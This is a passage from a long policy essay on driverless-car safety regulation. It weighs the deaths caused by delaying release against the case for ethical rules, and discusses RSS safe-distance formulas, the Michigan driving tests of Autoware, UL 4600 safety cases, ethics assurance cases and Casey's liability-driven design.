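*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves's guide to their model, states that users supply the pace of adoption and improvement as hypotheses. Kalra and Groves did not offer the model as a prediction, and events have differed from its early-release scenario. The scenario begins with the release of driverless cars in 2020, but nobody could buy one that year, and companies have since released rides in selected cities instead. In the scenario, deaths also rise with travel wherever people keep driving themselves. In 2025, however, road deaths fell by 6.7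 per cent although, as NHTSA reports, Americans drove about 0.9 per cent more.

The stricter policy in the study delays the cars by twenty years in pursuit of near-perfect safety. The study is therefore a strong argument against demanding near-perfect cars, but it has little bearing on a demand for published moral reasons, unless agreeing on those reasons would also take decades.

Kalra does not think regulators should allow the cars at the first possible moment either. She warns that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else, and she says the right time is "probably somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the report.

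### When driving yourself needs an excuse

If driverless cars become safer than human drivers, people who still drive themselves may need to justify doing so. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, imagine a time when driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve people's purposes about as well, and impose less risk of death and injury on others. They argue that when two ways of reaching the same end are about equally available, effective and costly, it is wrong to use one that imposes a significantly higher risk on other people. By that principle, driving yourself would be wrong if it were significantly riskier for others than using a driverless car.

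They defend the principle by asking why drunk driving is wrong. They think the best explanation is that it puts others at more risk than driving sober does, and that people can fairly be expected to accept some inconvenience to avoid that risk. Riding in a driverless car would usually be less inconvenient than finding a sober driver. The pleasure of driving doesn't justify the extra risk, just as the pleasure of drinking doesn't, and people who love driving can go to a race track. Someone who already owns an ordinary car and can't afford to switch may keep driving it.

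Bhargava and Berkey would also ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars for public roads. They compare this to compulsory vaccination, because each person who switches to a driverless car protects others too, and the benefit grows faster than the number who switch. They cite European Commission estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 US lives a year with a tenth of the market, 9,600 with half and 21,700 with nine-tenths. They think the ban would be easier to defend than a vaccine mandate because it doesn't interfere with anyone's body.

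The comparison with drunk driving is weak when the difference in risk is small. Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5 or 10 per cent higher risk as significant. But taking a scenic route that is 10 per cent longer also adds about 10 per cent to the risk, and few people would consider that comparable to driving drunk. Bhargava and Berkey more or less accept this consequence, because they believe that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already. Readers who disagree will want a much larger safety gap before they condemn ordinary drivers. The conditions are also far from being met, because a robotaxi that stays inside one city cannot replace a farmer's pickup.

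The principle seems to count against a regulator who keeps a safer car off the market, since that leaves everyone with only the riskier means. But its fourth condition concerns the risk to *others*, so a car that protected its own passengers and endangered cyclists would not meet it, however many lives it saved overall.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who operates on crash victims, also expects driving to become a choice "you'll have to explain". In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), he treats driverless cars as a public health measure that might do as much good as seat belts. Relying mostly on Waymo's figures, he takes it as established that its cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. He thinks a double standard is holding them back. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars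 stopped at junctions to wait for help from remote staff. Nobody was hurt, but the stalled cars got news coverage that the day's deaths in ordinary crashes did not.

In an earlier *New York Times* essay, Slotkin had compared the cars to a drug that works so well that researchers end the trial early, because it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, wrote that the essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo". Slotkin says nobody pays him for his advocacy and that he has no financial interest in any driverless car company, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026).

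The analogy has a more serious weakness than its author's motives. In a large drug trial, an independent committee usually sees all the data and advises whether to stop. With driverless cars, Waymo publishes its own figures and its competitors publish much less. Slotkin recognises the problem, and the open letter he organised with the cardiologist Eric Topol in May 2026 asked governments to make every company report its safety data in a standard form, as well as to remove unwarranted barriers to the cars.

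### A year's delay in numbers

A rough calculation shows how strong the argument from delay can be. Suppose driverless cars cover 10 per cent of US miles, and those miles are as dangerous as the rest. With human drivers, those miles would account for 3,664 of the 36,640 road deaths a year. If driverless cars halved that number, each year of delay would mean 1,832 more deaths.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the remaining 1,832 deaths happen in crashes where the car had a real choice of victim, and that the right moral rule would have prevented a third of those deaths. The rule would then save about six lives a year, and it would take 300 years to make up for the lives lost in a one-year delay.

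The total number of deaths and the share of miles don't affect the 300 years, because they scale both sides equally. If the cars prevent a fraction h of deaths, a fraction q of the rest involve a real choice, and the rule prevents a fraction s of those, then the rule needs

h / ((1 − h) × q × s)

years to repay one year's delay. The table varies the guesses, keeping s at a third.

| Assumption | Lives lost by a year's delay | Lives saved per year by the rule | Years to repay the delay |
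| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars halve deaths, 1% involve a real choice | 1,832 | 6 | 300 |
| Cars halve deaths, 10% involve a real choice | 1,832 | 61 | 30 |
| Cars cut deaths by 90%, 1% involve a real choice | 3,298 | 1 | 2,700 |
| Cars cut deaths by 10%, 1% involve a real choice | 366 | 11 | 33 |
| Cars no safer than people, 1% involve a real choice | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A tenth of US miles is about 330 billion a year, far more than any company drives today. Waymo had covered about 220 million miles in total by July 2026, and at the national average rate, human drivers would have had crashes that killed two or three people over that distance. So a year's delay now would lead to very few extra deaths in that year. Nearly all of the extra deaths would come later, and only if every later step also happened a year later, as Templeton assumes. That assumption is plausible if the delay stops companies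 from building up their fleets, but less so if they keep testing and improving in the meantime.

The most important assumption, shown in the last row of the table, is how safe the cars are compared with human drivers. If they are no safer, waiting loses no lives and the rule has only benefits. If they are 10 per cent more dangerous, releasing them causes 366 more deaths a year.

A bad rule that nobody could change later would also be a reason to wait, but a rule for rare crashes would have to do a great deal of harm to justify the delay. If it added six deaths a year, it would take three centuries to cause as many deaths as a year's delay. A bad policy for ordinary driving is more worrying. If the way the cars passed cyclists and parked vehicles raised the remaining deaths by 5 per cent, about 92 more people would die each year, and after 20 years the policy would have caused as many deaths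 as a year's delay. The same arithmetic supports the case for a public justification that covers everyday trade-offs. If outside scrutiny before release saved 92 lives a year, then after 20 months it would have saved as many lives as a month's delay had lost.

Makers can usually correct a bad policy once the cars are running. Slotkin reports that Waymo updated the software on its whole fleet in spring 2026 after an empty car drove into floodwater. It updated the fleet again in June, and suspended highway driving, after several cars entered sections closed for construction. The June update may not have been enough, since construction zones also led to the California freeway ban that Paoletto reported in November. And a company may be slower to correct a policy that favours its own passengers than one that embarrasses it.

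The argument can also fail if early release damages public trust. Suppose a scandal would delay the cars by five years and 9,160 people would die as a result. If releasing the cars a year early raised the chance of such a scandal by 20 percentage points, the expected deaths from the delay would equal the lives saved in the extra year.

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended its driverless permits, several executives resigned and General Motors eventually closed the company. A moral rule for unavoidable collisions would not have prevented any of this, though Cruise might have avoided some of the consequences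 if it had been in the habit of disclosing bad news.

### Safer than whom?

The philosopher Björn Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, agrees that rare crashes have had too much attention and that safety should come first. But he thinks the safety argument leaves most of the policy undecided, starting with what "safe" means. Roundabouts have more accidents than ordinary crossroads, but they are mostly minor, whereas those at crossroads are often severe. A regulator would therefore prefer crossroads if it counted all accidents, but roundabouts if it counted only deaths and serious injuries. Lundgren favours counting the serious harm. He also points out that, by a 2013 estimate, vehicle pollution kills more Americans than crashes do. If cheap robotaxis led people to travel much more, deaths from the extra pollution could offset some of the lives saved by safer driving,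 and the extra miles would also cause more crashes.

Lundgren wants to compare driverless cars with human drivers in the cars of the future, which may have alcohol locks, speed controls and attention monitors. According to figures Lundgren cites, human error is the main cause of about 93 per cent of US accidents, and intoxication accounts for a third of those errors. If alcohol locks, which stop a drunk person from starting a car, prevented all the accidents caused by intoxication, human drivers would have about 31 per cent fewer accidents. A driverless car that was 10 per cent safer than today's average driver would then be clearly less safe than a human driver in a car with an alcohol lock.

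Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, would go further and regulate driverless cars like commercial aviation, where almost no passengers die. He attributes the difference in safety between roads and aviation to what political leaders accept as "safe enough".

Supporters of early release have a fair reply to both. Alcohol locks have been on sale for decades, but Lundgren concedes that when he wrote, no country required them in all new cars. It makes little sense to hold back driverless cars because they compare badly with a policy that nobody has adopted, and governments could require the locks and allow driverless cars on the road at the same time. Holding only driverless cars to aviation's standard of near-zero deaths would keep people in the more dangerous cars they already have, which is the outcome Kalra and Groves warned about.

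The problem of measuring safety is harder to dismiss. Kalra and another RAND researcher, Susan Paddock, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher than the human one. Showing that it was 20 per cent lower would take about 11 billion miles. At its 2020 pace, Waymo alone would have needed some 1,100 years to drive that far. It has since greatly increased its annual mileage, and comparing injury rates gives an answer sooner because injuries are much more common than deaths.

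Still, most of the evidence can come only after release, so demanding conclusive proof beforehand would mean a long delay. Lundgren notes that regulators accept similar uncertainty about new models of ordinary cars, although those resemble cars already on the road.

### Lives saved and people wronged

A driverless fleet can reduce total deaths and still put some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers in some city kill 90 people in cars and 10 cyclists a year, and a driverless fleet would kill 40 people in cars and 15 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 55, so the fleet has a positive risk balance, meaning that it causes less harm overall than human drivers would. But cyclists would be 50% more likely to die, and they can complain that nobody asked them to accept more risk for the safety of people in cars.

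A friend of Templeton's raised a blunter version of this objection. When Templeton asked whether it would be acceptable for 100 people to die in testing if the cars then saved a million, the friend said no. Templeton agrees that we may not kill one person to save others. But he replies that testing and releasing driverless cars imposes small risks on many people, and that we already accept such risks for much smaller benefits, as when we let teenagers learn to drive in traffic or pizza chains deliver by car.

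This is a good reply to the charge of killing, because nobody selects the hundred and each bystander faces only a tiny risk. It is a less convincing reply to the cyclists, because a company that knows its fleet shifts risk onto them can predict that it will hurt cyclists, though not which ones.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Lundgren draws on, holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can sometimes override. Lundgren quotes a version in which the right is overridden whenever the total benefits outweigh the total risks. This hardly differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis and would not help the cyclists. Hansson prefers a stricter condition, under which the exposure must be part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The imaginary fleet does not meet this condition, because the cyclists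 end up worse off.

If their figures are right, supporters of early release can accept the stricter condition and give up little, since Waymo reports fewer injuries to pedestrians and cyclists as well as fewer serious crashes overall. Driverless cars make different mistakes from human drivers, so some people would still die who would have lived if humans had been driving. The same has been true of other safety measures. Early airbags killed some children and small adults who sat too close to the dashboard, and regulators kept the airbags but let makers reduce their force. For driverless cars, regulators could address the cyclists' complaint by requiring, before release, that the risk not rise for pedestrians or for cyclists, with each group counted separately.

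## How structural safety criteria work

A regulator cannot tell whether a fleet injures fewer cyclists than human drivers do until the fleet has driven many miles, so the evidence before release has to come from the car's design and from tests. Engineers have developed several ways of producing this evidence, none of which requires choosing between ethical theories.

### Formal driving rules

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculate the safe distance that learner drivers are told to keep from the car in front. They worked for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and they call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

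*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an alternative to counting crashes. It assumes that society will accept driverless cars only if they kill a thousand times less often than human drivers, or about once in a billion hours of driving. Checking that on the road would take some 30 billion miles, and the count would have to start again whenever engineers changed the planning software. No design can rule out every crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

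The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if somebody else fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

For the first rule, the minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

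or zero if that comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, w is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula allows for a bad case on both sides. Until it responds, the rear car speeds up at a rate a, the most the rules allow, and it then brakes at b, the least they allow. The front car brakes at B, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect.

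Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before it responds, then covers another 57.8 metres while it brakes. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The minimum gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If b is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the rear car's braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the minimum gap to about 24.

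When the gap is smaller than d, the situation counts as dangerous, and the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The rear car starts from a safe position, and after each dangerous moment it either returns to a safe one or stops before the cars touch. They give similar definitions for lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and show that nobody would collide if all road users followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving machines, to reproduce the proof for cars following one another.

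The model also determines responsibility for a crash, which falls on any road user who did not respond to the dangerous situation as the rules require. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that kept exactly the minimum gap of 43 metres could hit it at about 23 km/h, but the front car would be responsible. Occasionally, nobody in the crash is to blame under the rules. For example, a car may swerve round a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the car behind may be unable to do the same. The second car is not to blame for hitting the vehicle, because it was entitled to assume that the first was keeping a safe distance.

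A fleet could follow RSS perfectly and still injure a lot of people in crashes for which it is not responsible. For example, a car with a green light may drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and if she steps out too late for it to stop, it is not responsible. The fifth rule also determines what the car does in some of the cases philosophers argue about. In Nyholm and Smids's example of the heavy truck, the car would not be allowed to save its five passengers by swerving into the pedestrian on the pavement.

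The proof holds only if the values it assumes are accurate. If engineers assume that a car following at 24 metres can brake at 6 m/s², but a wet road limits it to 4 m/s², it could hit the car in front at about 45 km/h. Extreme caution is no solution, because a car that allowed for infinitely hard braking ahead would have to treat every moving vehicle as if it were standing still. The minimum gap in the example would be 68 metres with braking of 4 m/s², or 49 metres with 6 m/s², and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow. The choice is partly moral because, as *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out, the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

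The formula also doesn't help when the car hasn't detected an object. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a round-table discussion, the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes testing a widely used computer vision system that often failed to detect people in high-visibility clothing. With a little visual noise, it missed people in yellow who were obvious to anyone watching the video.

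Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would guard against such failures with at least two independent sensing systems. If each system misses a pedestrian once in 30,000 hours, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a billion hours, provided that their errors are independent. The errors won't be independent if engineers trained both systems on pictures with too few people in yellow jackets, because both may then miss the same people.

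### Driving tests

A mathematical proof about a model of driving doesn't show that a particular car drives like the model. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported detailed results from trying their two-part test on Autoware.Universe, free driving software that many researchers use but that may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

The first part covers 14 skills, including following another car, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. The crash types it represents made up 63.3 per cent of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. To design the cases in which another car cuts in, the researchers extracted 11,701 real examples from traffic recordings. For each combination of gap and speed, they calculated how hard the car behind would have to brake and compared that with how hard human drivers had braked. In a high-risk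 case, the car has to brake harder than 99 per cent of those drivers did. The researchers leave out trivial cases and those that would require harder braking than any human driver in the data managed, so the test contains no unavoidable collisions by design.

The car attempts each case three times. If it collides even once, it fails that skill, and if it fails one skill, it fails this part of the test. According to Liu and colleagues, we can be 95 per cent confident that a car has a skill if it passes every case for that skill, but this assumes that a car which copes with one case will very probably cope with similar ones. They sensibly count fewer cases as similar when the case is harder, but neural networks sometimes react very differently to nearly identical situations.

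Autoware passed six skills and failed these eight:

| Situation | Attempts | Collisions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 99 | 78 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the car's lane | 153 | 109 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left across the car's path | 297 | 165 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 222 | 102 | 46% |
| Turning right | 111 | 36 | 32% |
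| Merging into a roundabout | 120 | 8 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 216 | 6 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 7 | 3% |

The pedestrian results show why a tester needs to examine skills separately. The software hit nobody in 150 attempts at marked crosswalks, and it usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. Away from crosswalks, it hit the pedestrian nearly four times out of five.

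The researchers also grade how much room and time the car leaves, but these grades don't affect whether it passes. When another vehicle drifted into the car's lane from the side, they classed Autoware's driving during the approach as aggressive in 51 per cent of attempts, but it still passed because it never made contact. A car that habitually overtook cyclists with little room could also pass if it never hit one.

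The second part, which estimates the car's crash rate, takes place in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, among simulated drivers who make human mistakes, such as overlooking a neighbouring car. Crashes in realistic traffic are so rare that the computer would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving, so the researchers make dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles far more common and correct for this afterwards. The estimated chance of a crash on a lap is

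(1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × P(crash | xᵢ)

where n is the number of laps and xᵢ is everything the other vehicles do on lap i. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that happening in realistic traffic and q(xᵢ) its probability in the more dangerous version. If a reckless cut-in happens a thousand times more often in the simulator than on the road, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

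After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware was about one crash every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The simulator also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. The software sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after changing its path to avoid another car, which its developers fixed once the researchers reported it. When the software had the right of way, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in front of it, and this led to several crashes of the kind that the third rule of RSS is meant to prevent.

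Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that simulators cannot provide this kind of evidence. Even if a simulator predicts crashes correctly for one way of driving, a new program may behave oddly and confuse real drivers in a way nobody has modelled. The Michigan researchers check their simulator by comparing simulated human drivers, who crash 2.93 times per million miles, with real ones, who crash 3.00 times. This very close match doesn't answer the objection, because it concerns only human driving. The simulator is convincing when it shows that a car is a thousand times worse than people, but if it showed a car to be 20 per cent better, the errors in the model could easily be larger than the difference.

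The study has other gaps, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They gave the software the true position of everything around it, so the results don't measure how well it detects objects. The tests covered daytime driving in good weather on roads with a 30 mph limit, and only one of the 14 skills, stopping at a red light, tested obedience to traffic law. On the real track, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, which requires the driver to watch the road, passed all ten cases it attempted. This shows that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help, but ten cases covering two skills are little evidence of how safe the car is.

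### Safety cases

Tests like these are most useful as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company claims that its car will stop for pedestrians at night anywhere in its operational design domain. It might split this into two claims, that the sensors detect pedestrians in the dark and that the car brakes in time once they do. The evidence for the first could be 10,000 recorded encounters. The company then has to argue that this evidence is good enough, for instance because the encounters include people in wheelchairs and in yellow jackets. An outsider who disagrees can identify the weak step.

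The standard ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller, and ISO 21448 covers harm that arises when nothing is broken but the sensors or the specification aren't good enough. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first issued in 2020 with Koopman as its main technical contributor, deals with the safety case for the whole vehicle. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that UL 4600 contains criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. The standard also has long lists of things that people writing a safety case should consider.

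According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a draft of the standard, UL 4600 does not prescribe particular tests of perception. A company must report at least how often the car misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there, but can otherwise choose its evidence.

This flexibility suits a technology that changes every year, but it gives the company a lot of discretion. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that under UL 4600 the writer of the safety case also defines what "safe" means. But the standard strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. Car makers have traditionally judged each hazard separately, so many acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable total without anyone noticing.

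Waymo has published an outline of its approach. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company tests its software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that a readiness review must approve each release, and that staff then monitor whether the cars perform as well as expected when the release was approved. Waymo later organised this work into a safety case with acceptance criteria for several layers of hazard, from the car's design to its behaviour and daily operation. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the safety case and describes a separate step, the Case Credibility Assessment, that checks whether its argument and evidence deserve trust.

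On its safety website, Waymo calls its crash statistics a "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by the safety case. This order is right because the statistics do not exist until the cars are on the road. However, it means the public can see the results of Waymo's decisions in some detail but very little of the evidence behind them.

Koopman wants every company, before release, to meet the industry's own standards and have a credible safety case showing that its cars will be at least as safe as human drivers "with ample margin for error". When the industry first attracted large investments, he put the necessary margin at 10 to 100 times safer, because the public would see the person a driverless car had killed and not the people it had saved, and because real roads would turn out harder than the tests. The second reason is a good one to doubt that a company could reliably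 identify a car that is 10 per cent safer, the threshold for early release in Kalra and Groves's model. But it doesn't show that waiting for a tenfold margin would save lives if cars with a smaller margin really were safer.

### Ethical decisions in the same format

A safety case can be sound and still leave out who bears the remaining risk. British law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can meet this requirement but distribute the risk differently.

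Engineers can reduce risk fairly in two ways, by the same amount for each group or to the same level for each group. Suppose that a car's first design would injure ten pedestrians and four passengers over some distance, and that engineers can prevent any six of these injuries. If they reduce both risks by the same amount, seven pedestrians and one passenger get hurt. If they reduce both to the same level, four pedestrians and four passengers do. The total is eight either way, so a criterion based on total injuries can't distinguish between the two designs.

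Menon and Alexander, computer scientists at the universities of Hertfordshire and York, propose that developers write down such choices in an ethics assurance case. Like a safety case, it consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The developers must first show that they followed a professional code of conduct. They then specify the ethics that will govern the car's behaviour, show that these fit the law and social norms of the places where it will drive, and describe the resulting trade-offs in a "risk profile". They translate the profile into design requirements and test whether the car meets them. After release, they watch for new behaviour that conflicts with the stated ethics.

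If the car fails its ethical tests, the developers have to revise the requirements or the design. If serious doubts about their professional conduct arise at the start, the project may stop altogether.

The method assumes that the car will comply with human rights law but does not prescribe an ethical theory, so a developer could base its choices on utilitarian or Kantian grounds. The method can show that the car behaves as the company said it would, but not that the company chose well. The requirement to fit local norms provides some check on those choices, since a car that openly put its passengers' convenience before children's lives near a school would presumably fail it.

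Menon and Alexander also hold that developers should tell the public about these trade-offs, because people cannot consent to a risk they don't know about. They add that self-interest might lead a company to choose behaviour that reduces its own culpability, and they cite the RSS paper on this point. A published risk profile would make such a choice harder to hide.

This comes close to publicly justifying risk trade-offs, the most modest kind of moral basis, and it suggests that companies could provide such a basis with tools they already use. But the paper leaves a worked case for a real car and a catalogue of risk profiles for later work. The approach also would not satisfy everyone who wants ethics settled first. In the round-table discussion, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers asks for an explanation, before release, of how the car itself represents and uses ethical knowledge, while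 Menon and Alexander require that only of the people who build it.

### Good averages and negligent driving

Companies often describe their safety goal as a positive risk balance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) expresses it as

k × λₓ(car) < λₓ(human)

where λₓ is how often injuries of severity x occur, and the inequality has to hold at each of three levels of severity. Setting k above one builds in a safety margin. A company therefore can't make up for extra deaths with fewer bruises. But within each level the rule still uses a total, and a total can conceal quite different kinds of driving.

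Koopman and Widen list negligence among the reasons beating the average human driver is not enough. They describe a robotaxi that entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire engine with its siren and lights on, and another that ran into the back of an articulated bus because it was tracking only the front half. They also describe a maker that had to recall a driving system it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

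Suppose that human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over some distance and a driverless fleet would injure 20, five of them because the cars roll through stop signs. Although the fleet is five times safer than human drivers, those five victims have a legitimate complaint, because the company could have prevented their injuries by changing a setting. A court would not excuse a human driver for hitting someone at a stop sign just because she had driven safely for the previous twenty years.

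A defender of averages can reply that the human figure includes far more negligence, such as drunk driving and texting, and that withdrawing the fleet because of the five would mean 100 people get hurt instead of 20. This is a good argument against withdrawing the cars, but not against making the company fix them, which would reduce the 20 to 15.

Another reply is to publish more detailed figures. Waymo divides its crashes into 11 types and reports injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, so a serious weakness in one area could show up even if the overall rate were excellent. But these figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a crash in which the driverless car ran a stop sign is counted the same way as one in which a drunk driver hit it.

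Negligence is also harder to define when there is no driver whose attention can lapse. It might mean that a company knew about a fault and did nothing, which only its internal records would show, or that the car drove worse than a competent person would in the same situation. RSS provides a precise test for the second kind by checking whether the car kept its distance and responded as the rules require. The Michigan test provides another, since it uses situations that human drivers have handled. A regulator who used such tests alongside the average would catch much of what worries Koopman and Widen.

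### Duties after release

According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), the difficulty with any risk target is deciding before deployment whether the car will meet it. Nobody can be sure, so most safety schemes continue once the cars are in service.

UL 4600 requires companies to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case still holds. If a company has claimed that its cars notice pedestrians at least 40 metres away, it can record how often they fail to notice one until it is closer. A rising number would show that part of the safety case is wrong, perhaps before anyone gets hurt. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard and the literature around it give many examples of indicators but often don't explain how each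 one contributes to safety. It proposes making that reasoning explicit and adding indicators to check that the first ones work as expected.

In the United States, companies must also report crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. They must report any contact that allegedly caused injury or damage, whereas NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers never reach the police. Outsiders can use the reports to check a company's claims, but only if the company tells the truth, and Cruise was not truthful about the woman its car had dragged.

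Crash reports also miss harm that involves no crash. The San Francisco fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, often by stopping in the way. Eleven of them took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Nobody has definitively shown that these delays injured anyone, but a car that stops whenever it is unsure can endanger a patient waiting for an ambulance.

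NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and require a recall, which for a driverless car usually means new software. It looks for a specific fault or a pattern of crashes and has not historically asked whether the vehicle is safer overall than human drivers. A fleet with an excellent average safety record can therefore still be recalled for rolling through stop signs, which answers much of Koopman's objection. But a pattern takes time to emerge. One series of collisions between partly automated cars and emergency vehicles grew to include at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and a death.

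If a recall is too slow, a regulator with the necessary powers can stop the service, as California did with Cruise in 2023 and, on freeways only, with Waymo in November 2026. Stopping the cars limits how many people a fault can hurt, but only after somebody discovers it. It also sends passengers back to human drivers. If a fleet is much safer than human drivers in most conditions, barring it only from the roads where the fault matters will usually do less harm than taking every car out of service.

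## The case that traffic law and the duty of care are enough

Engineers who write safety criteria still have to decide how much risk is reasonable. Courts and legislatures have been deciding that for human drivers for more than a century. Some lawyers and engineers think the resulting law sufficiently describes what road users owe one another, so a company only has to make its cars comply with it. Bryan Casey, then a Stanford law student, based this view on what he predicted companies would do, while the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and his co-authors base it on what companies ought to do.

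### Designing for expected liability

*Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) starts from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that a bad man who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules still wants to avoid paying damages and going to jail. The law can therefore give him as much reason to behave well as a good man has. Casey expects profit-seeking companies to design driverless cars as this bad man would. They will try to prevent the harms that a court would make them pay for, and they have no financial reason to prevent the rest.

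In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars, too close for a driverless car to stop. The car can either hit all five or swerve so sharply that it overturns and injures its passenger. He compares two legal rules. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm its car does, whoever was at fault. Under contributory negligence, victims get nothing if their own carelessness contributed to the accident.

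The table uses illustrative figures and assumes damages of $2 million per injury. It also applies California's comparative fault rule, which Casey leaves out. This rule reduces a victim's damages by the victim's share of the blame.

| Legal rule | Cost of hitting the five | Cost of swerving | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $2 million | Swerve |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $2 million | Hit the five |
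| Comparative fault, teenagers 70% to blame | $3 million | $2 million | Swerve |
| Comparative fault, teenagers 90% to blame | $1 million | $2 million | Hit the five |

The cheaper choice changes from row to row, although the moral situation stays the same. Under comparative fault, the cheaper choice depends on whether a jury would assign the teenagers more or less than 80 per cent of the blame.

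The same reasoning applies to precautions in ordinary driving. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, people are negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden B is less than P × L, the probability of an accident times the resulting loss. Casey points out that a company will count only the part of the loss it expects to pay. Suppose better software for passing cyclists would cost $4 million a year and prevent $10 million in losses from injuries. Under Hand's formula, the company would be negligent not to buy it. But if the company expects to pay for only 30 per cent of those losses, perhaps because many cyclists never sue, the software would save it only $3 million.

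Casey cites Tesla, whose driver-assistance system closely followed the posted speed limit, as evidence that companies already think this way. Even a small change in speed across a whole fleet could save lives or cause deaths, yet nobody expected Tesla to commission a philosophical treatise on the right speed for each road. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every moral choice in driving needs a new theory. But a speed limit only sets a maximum and doesn't determine how much a car should slow down for a row of parked vans.

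Casey concedes in a note that insurance, bad publicity and uncertainty about the courts complicate the calculation. The uncertainty may matter more than he allows, because no company can know what juries will do before the first such case. Gerdes thinks a maker whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. If a jury added $9 million in punitive damages because the company had programmed its car to sacrifice the passenger, swerving would cost $11 million under strict liability, and hitting the five would be cheaper.

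### The duty of care in a crash

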